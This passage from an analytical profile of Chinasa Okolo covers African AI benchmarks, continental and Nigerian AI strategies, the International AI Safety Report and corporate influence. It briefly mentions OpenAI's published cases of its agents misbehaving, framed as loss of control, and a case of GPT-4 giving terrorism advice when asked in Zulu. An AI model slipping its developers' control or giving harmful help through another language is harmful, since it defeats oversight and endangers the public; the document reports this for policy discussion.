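Afolabi, Kozodoi and colleagues (2026) showed why that matters in *NaijaFacts*. Native speakers of Nigerian languages wrote 100 questions on population and health statistics, and the team asked eight models these questions about Nigeria, Britain and the United States in five languages. When asked in English, the models averaged 49 to 50% on Britain and the United States and 20% on Nigeria. Asking in Yorùbá lowered the average on Nigeria by another nine percentage points. The highest score on Nigeria in any language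 was 31%. Letting the models reply in English barely helped, so they mostly lacked the facts rather than the ability to express them. Most of the Nigerian questions draw on a single survey report, so the test covers fewer independent facts than the number of questions suggests.

Afolabi and colleagues then questioned the frontier model that had performed best, in English, about all 54 African countries. It scored 26% on statistics but 98% on politics and 96% on culture. Okolo was right that tests need local content, but a leading model now answers questions about African culture far more accurately than her description of the field suggests.

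All of these tests measure ability. A model could pass the school certificate and still help a swindler write convincingly in Yorùbá, so safety needs separate tests, which are at an earlier stage. In October 2026, Azime, Alabi and colleagues were still working out which languages to include in future safety benchmarks (*African Languages AI Safety Readiness Report*, 2026). They judged that 58 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages had enough support to be candidates at some level, and that the rest needed basic groundwork first.

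### "Speculative existential risks"

In her fifth recommendation, Okolo wrote that safety discussions had focused disproportionately on "speculative existential risks", meaning threats to humanity's survival, and had played down present harms. She gave no count of papers, funding or summit sessions to support this. In Brookings' *Is open-access AI the great safety equalizer for African countries?*, Chege cited an estimate that safety research of all kinds made up only 2% of AI research between 2017 and 2022. If that estimate is right, present and future harms were both neglected, and shifting attention from one to the other would be a poor remedy.

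Kereopa-Yorke made the complaint most forcefully at the February event, accusing the safety movement of "chasing undefined futures" while Pacific communities lost water to data centres and faced rising seas. Chege, who works at ILINA, a programme that trains African AI safety researchers, took another view. She defined AI safety as preventing harm to society from the most advanced systems, including present risks that could grow, and argued that Western frameworks may underestimate those risks in poorer countries. Autonomous weapons, for example, would do far more damage in a region that already has violent conflict and weak institutions. Kraprayoon made a similar point about crime. Scam centres in Myanmar and Cambodia already involve hundreds of thousands of people, and better AI would make them more effective.

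Three months later Okolo co-wrote one of the clearest statements of this reply, *Building regional capacity for AI safety and security in Africa* (2025). Her co-authors were Joanna Wiaterek and Cecil Abungu, who had earlier led a paper on why Global South countries should care about highly capable AI. The three warned that advanced AI could cause mass devastation "or even human extinction" before its promised benefits arrived, and expected the effects to be worse in Africa. Since extinction would be equally bad everywhere, their argument about Africa applies to lesser disasters, such as cyberattacks, terrorism and manipulated elections, where a country with fewer defences suffers more.

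They proposed that the Africa AI Council, a new body to coordinate the continent's AI plans, immediately convene a group of safety experts and then set up a permanent task force to test models and advise governments. They overstated one supporting point by describing Africa as excluded from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes, although Chege had told Okolo's event in February that Kenya had joined.

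Okolo's two positions are compatible if she meant only that extinction gets too large a share of attention. They are harder to reconcile on whether the risk is merely speculative. The later text has three authors, so it is unclear how far she had changed her mind.

The word "speculative" has become harder to defend since OpenAI published cases of misbehavior by its own agents, AI systems that carry out tasks by themselves. The cases show that developers already struggle to control what their systems do. That problem is behind many extinction scenarios, though the cases don't show that AI will destroy humanity. Loss of control should now be counted among the present harms, and African governments that buy these agents will have to deal with it too.

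Okolo's argument about neglect still holds, because it doesn't depend on extinction being unlikely. A labeller who has panic attacks needs treatment however likely a catastrophe is. Testing safety in English also leaves people who use other languages exposed to both old and new dangers. Wiaterek and colleagues cited a case in which GPT-4 gave advice on committing terrorism when asked in Zulu. Someone has to look for such failures in the languages and places where they occur, and Tech Policy Press' *Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* argues for African institutions that can do so.

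The people best placed to do that work often lack the computing hardware for it. Chege cited a study of data scientists on Zindi, an African platform for machine learning competitions. Only 1% had their own access to the specialised chips that AI research usually requires, and 4% paid to use them through the cloud. The other 95% relied on ordinary laptops or free online services. In Kenya, one of the specialised chips cost 75% of annual GDP per person.

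## Advising governments, founding Technecultura and working at the UN

Okolo has also helped to write official documents. Her biographies list the African Union's Continental AI Strategy, Nigeria's National AI Strategy and the International AI Safety Report. The African Union (AU) credit is the least straightforward, because the AU produced two documents on AI and Okolo's name appears in the less important one.

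### The African Union's strategy and roadmap

In 2019 the African Union's (AU) digital ministers called for a working group on a common African position on AI. By 2022 the AU's development agency, AUDA-NEPAD, and a panel of scientists who advise the AU on new technologies were drafting a continental AI strategy. *Strategy as Governance* (Yilma and Wodajo, 2025) found it unclear whether these two bodies were continuing the ministers' project or running their own. Okolo joined the two bodies' work in June 2022 as a "drafting member", working from the United States while still a doctoral student.

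AUDA-NEPAD held a workshop in Addis Ababa in August 2023 to finish the text. In *Artificial Intelligence Experts envision a transformative future for Africa*, AUDA-NEPAD quoted Okolo, one of three experts, on science education and AI careers for young Africans. A draft, by then called a "roadmap", followed in February 2024. AUDA-NEPAD (2024) named the scientific panel and its secretariat as authors and listed Okolo among 27 researchers.

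The drafters wanted an African AI research institute working across several countries, a second institute for digital entrepreneurs, shared regional data centres and tax cuts to help small firms adopt AI. They also wanted ways to audit and explain AI systems. Okolo may have worked on the part about explanation, which was the subject of her doctorate, but the list does not show who worked on which part, and calls for explainable AI were common by then.

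The AU's Executive Council adopted the strategy itself in July 2024, after the AU Commission had prepared it with technical support from UNESCO. The acknowledgements in the *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy* (2024) list about 50 people, mostly officials, but not Okolo or any of the other 26 researchers from the roadmap. The AU also thanked unnamed African experts, so some of the earlier work may have reached the final text, but Okolo's share of it cannot be identified. "Consulting expert", her title in a 2026 biography from the Mastercard Center for Inclusive Growth, is a safer description than "drafting member".

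The strategy aims to spread the benefits of AI in fields such as farming and health, limit its risks, build infrastructure and skills, cooperate across borders, and attract investment. The AU asked its members to write national strategies and keep AI talent on the continent. It told its Commission to hold a yearly conference on AI safety and security and form an expert group on AI's effects on peace. The timetable sets aside 2025 and 2026 for governance frameworks and fundraising, so in late 2026 the strategy is still in its preparatory phase. A review is due in 2027, and the main projects are due to start in 2028.

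Yilma and Wodajo doubt that the AU meant its AI strategy mainly as a plan for governing AI. Moussa Faki Mahamat, who then chaired the Commission, told ministers that the strategy and a companion text would serve as "advocacy instruments" in talks on the UN's Global Digital Compact, which governments adopted two months later. AUDA-NEPAD released its roadmap as a supplement to the strategy in February 2025. By late 2025 Yilma and Wodajo could find AI bills in only two African countries, Morocco and Ethiopia, and Morocco had no AI strategy before its bill.

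Spiniello (2026), in *Towards a Fourth Digital Empire?*, treats the strategy as an example of how African states can agree on priorities before international talks reach their final stages. Such a negotiating position can be useful, but, as Okolo argued at Brookings, a strategy cannot replace regulation.

### Nigeria's strategy

Nigeria's communications ministry published a draft National AI Strategy in August 2024, the month Okolo's consultancy there ended. It has five pillars: infrastructure, a national AI ecosystem, adoption across the economy, responsible development and governance. Okolo was an "expert consultant" according to her CV and a "drafting member" according to later biographies. The ministry had consulted more than 100 specialists at a workshop that April, and Okolo's CV has only half a line about her work on the strategy, so her share cannot be identified.

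The government has since turned to laws and institutions. In January 2026 an organisation of Nigerians abroad welcomed the government's move towards a comprehensive legal framework for AI (Quick News Africa, *NiDO-Worldwide hails FG’s move to establish comprehensive AI legal framework*, 2026). In June the minister, Bosun Tijani, presented his vision for a National AI Trust. *Nigeria Launches Vision for National AI Trust* (Whitehead, 2026) reported that the trust would be the first institution of its kind in the world. In November Tijani was still describing the government's work as laying a foundation. These are statements of intent, so it is hard to credit the strategy with results yet.

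### The International AI Safety Report

Okolo's role in the International AI Safety Report is better established. Governments commissioned the report after the 2023 summit at Bletchley Park as a shared account of the evidence on advanced AI, and Britain's science department supports it. Okolo joined in February 2024 as an "expert contributing writer" through Mila, an AI institute in Quebec. An interim version appeared that May. The first full edition followed in January 2025 and lists Okolo in its writing group.

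The 2025 edition covers malicious use, malfunctions and wider effects on society. The writers found good evidence for some harms, including scams, fake sexual images and biased decisions. They reported that experts disagreed about whether and when people might lose control of AI systems, a more careful position than Okolo took in late 2023. They made no policy recommendations. The effects on society they covered include the gap between countries in AI research and development, which is Okolo's specialty, but the list of writers does not show who wrote which section. A second edition came out in February 2026, and Okolo's recent biographies describe her role as a past one.

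### Technecultura and its papers

Okolo probably founded Technecultura in the first half of 2025, though she has not published a founding date. Her CV from early that year does not list it, and it existed before she left Brookings.

Technecultura describes itself as a research institute, policy incubator and creative hub that works for "global equity in AI". It offers research and evaluations of AI models, advice to governments and regional bodies on strategies and standards, and talks and workshops. Its website lists eight publications, all with Okolo as an author or contributor. Brookings published three, and another is the International AI Safety Report. Technecultura published none of the eight itself, and three date from 2024, probably before it existed. For now it looks more like a home for its founder's work than an organisation with its own research programme.

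Two of the eight are academic papers from 2025, each with another researcher as first author. For *African Data Ethics*, Teanna Barrett, Okolo and colleagues analysed 50 documents on the ethics of data in sub-Saharan Africa and grouped the recurring ideas into six principles:

- challenge imbalances of power
- assert people's right to decide what happens to their data
- invest in local data institutions and infrastructure
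- use communal practices
- put marginalised communities at the centre
- uphold the common good

They then compared these with seven other frameworks written for particular peoples or perspectives. The frameworks shared most of their values but interpreted them differently. Because the study examined documents, it can show what people advocate but not what data scientists in Lagos or Nairobi do. The principles may also conflict. If a village agreed to share its health records for everyone's benefit but one family objected, a principle of communal decision-making would not settle whether that family could refuse.

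The other paper, *Examining the Cultural Encoding of Gender Bias in LLMs for Low-Resourced African Languages*, is by Abigail Oppong, Hellina Hailu Nigatu and Okolo. They chose two languages that mark gender differently. Twi, spoken in Ghana, has one pronoun for "he" and "she", so a model translating a sentence about a doctor into English has to pick a gender that the original leaves open. Amharic, spoken in Ethiopia, marks gender even in the word for "you", so there the model has to pick when translating from English. They tested language models on translation, sentence completion and image generation, found gender bias in the output, and argued that culture and social structure, as well as grammar, help to explain it. The two languages show that a test designed for English would miss some of these choices, but they are too few to separate the effect of grammar from that of other differences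 between Ghana and Ethiopia.

Okolo continued her work on African regulation with *Artificial intelligence and data governance in Africa*, a survey of the continent written with Abiero and Musoni and published by the European think tank ECDPM on 25 November 2026. The three mapped data protection laws, data strategies and AI strategies in every African region and found uneven progress. They also traced outside influences, including competition between the United States and China and the "Brussels effect", in which foreign companies and governments adopt European rules because they want access to the European market.

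Okolo and colleagues concluded that governments must work on data infrastructure, institutions, regional coordination and ethical accountability at the same time. In 2024 Okolo had proposed starting with data protection law. The newer advice is more complete but harder to carry out, since a ministry with a handful of specialists must choose what to do first.

### At the United Nations and the World Bank

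Biographies differ on Okolo's title and status at the UN. The Mastercard Center lists her as a policy specialist at the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), while the Social Science Research Council says she "consults for" the UN and the World Bank. These descriptions probably refer to the same job, because UN offices often employ specialists as consultants. She had already briefed diplomats for ODET in February 2025, according to her list of talks.

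Okolo described part of the work at a roundtable on 20 February 2026, during the India AI Impact Summit in New Delhi. She said she had read nearly every application for the UN's new international scientific panel on AI (transcript in Digital Watch, *Toward Collective Action*, 2026). She had expected four or five African members and was pleased to see eight. Africans hold a fifth of the panel's 40 seats, slightly more than Africa's share of the world's population. Okolo added that inclusion does not always lead to change.

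Her World Bank fellowship is in a unit that studies poverty and inequality. According to BellaNaija's *Nigerian AI Researcher Chinasa T. Okolo Joins World Bank*, she contributes to the *World Development Report*, the bank's main annual publication, and develops AI models for social and economic development. She told the roundtable that in her work with the bank she had seen suppliers "bombarding" African governments with AI products. She thought many of the products were unnecessary and said governments often lacked the staff to judge them. She wanted countries to set up AI safety institutes so they could test products without relying on lenders, foreign organisations or charities.

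### Companies and national strategies

Around the time of the Delhi summit, Okolo wrote and spoke mostly about corporate influence. In an interview for AI Now Institute's *Reframing Impact* (2026), she said that someone from a company such as Google, Meta or OpenAI is present whenever she takes part in policy meetings. She was especially wary of Meta. In her view, the company promotes its open-weight models, which anyone can download, and avoids questions about harm on platforms such as WhatsApp. She said Meta had also helped draft national AI strategies in African countries, including Nigeria, and that large technology companies press governments to weaken privacy rules.

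In *Corporate Interests Must Not Co-Opt Africa's AI Moment*, published in Pan African Review, Okolo wrote that Google and Microsoft had also supported the drafting of Nigeria's strategy. She worked on that strategy, so she is well placed to know who took part. However, she did not name any passage that the companies changed, and they could have taken part in the consultation without controlling it.

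Her best evidence comes from Brazil, where, she wrote, lobbying by OpenAI, Meta, Amazon and Google in 2025 led the government to remove content recommendation algorithms from the high-risk category in its AI bill. She expected African governments to be more vulnerable to such lobbying because they have fewer people able to regulate the technology. That is plausible for future laws, but companies have less reason to lobby over a strategy, because it does not oblige them to do anything.

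Okolo also counted foundations, aid agencies and UN bodies among the outside influences. By that standard, the AU's strategy was subject to outside influence too, since UNESCO supported it. Like many researchers she writes about, Okolo has outside support herself, including from Google, Oracle and the MacArthur Foundation, according to her website. In *A Lesson for the Global Majority on External AI Influence*, she wrote that she was "not completely opposed" to such partnerships, because many governments have no other reliable way to fund research.

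She proposed five safeguards: independent regulators with public funding, disclosure of lobbying and contract terms, support for local products, shared African rules, and better training and pay for officials. Disclosure could start soonest, because publishing a contract costs almost nothing. A well-paid independent regulator needs public money, and governments turn to partners because they lack it.

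### What a cheap contract costs later

Okolo told the AI Now Institute that governments should look beyond the opening price. A company may offer a system cheaply for the first couple of years, and the bill may become unaffordable as more people use it. If a ministry pays a tenth of the normal price during a trial, then full price for ten times as many users, its bill rises a hundredfold. Falling AI prices could soften the increase, but a ministry that depends on the system has little bargaining power. Jonathan Shock, a mathematician at the University of Cape Town, said at the roundtable that an agency that hands its work to a company's software may also lose the skills it needs to take the work back.

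Contracts may also give away data. Okolo cited a health agreement that she said would give the United States access to sensitive Kenyan data for decades, which she called unreasonable. Although that agreement is between two governments and so is not evidence of what companies demand, it illustrates why someone with technical knowledge should read the terms before a minister signs.

### The case for partnership

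African governments have reasons to work with these companies. The AU wrote in its strategy that African private financing for AI was insignificant, and it wanted money and technical help from companies worldwide, including those that profit from data about African users. Tijani argued similarly in Jeremiah (2026), *FG laying solid AI foundation for businesses to thrive*, that the state can carry out reforms but private investment has to turn them into businesses and jobs. In January 2026, OpenAI and the Gates Foundation announced a $50 million programme to bring AI into health care, starting in Rwanda, and such sums matter to small health systems.

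On a panel in Morocco in May 2025, Okolo raised the danger of corporate capture, and an employee of an American chipmaker replied by listing the company's projects in Africa. Okolo objected that free computing and training do not make up for lobbying against regulation. She is right, though the training can still be useful.

Philip Thigo, Kenya's special envoy on technology, argued at the Delhi roundtable that governments cannot realistically refuse AI because their young populations already use it. But companies want government business, so officials have the most bargaining power just before they sign a contract, and he thought African countries usually fail to use it. He wanted them to write safety tests and audits into the terms, avoid depending on one supplier and keep a local alternative. A government could do much of this without an AI law, but it would still need people who can tell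 whether a product has passed the tests. Okolo wants safety institutes to provide that expertise.

### Learning from other governments

Okolo also wants Global Majority governments to ask one another what has worked. For example, one country may have built small language models while another accepted a large national model sponsored by OpenAI. Officials could compare what each approach cost, whether it made social services easier to deliver and whether it helped the state communicate with linguistic minorities. She thinks politicians rarely have such detailed conversations because they are usually looking for partners and funding.

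AI failures in Africa are particularly hard to learn about. Okolo told the roundtable that when she searches databases of AI incidents for "Africa", she gets results about African Americans. She knew of disputes in Nigeria and South Africa in which students struggled to challenge marks from automated grading, but she had heard of such cases mainly through social media. A database of African incidents would help if governments and universities reported their own mistakes, but they have little incentive to do so.

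National rivalry is another obstacle. Thigo advised African governments to "stop competing" over who builds the best data centres, which he called a waste of money. Universities may find cooperation easier. On the day of the roundtable, the University of Cape Town announced the African Compute Initiative, which will let researchers elsewhere on the continent use its specialised chips.
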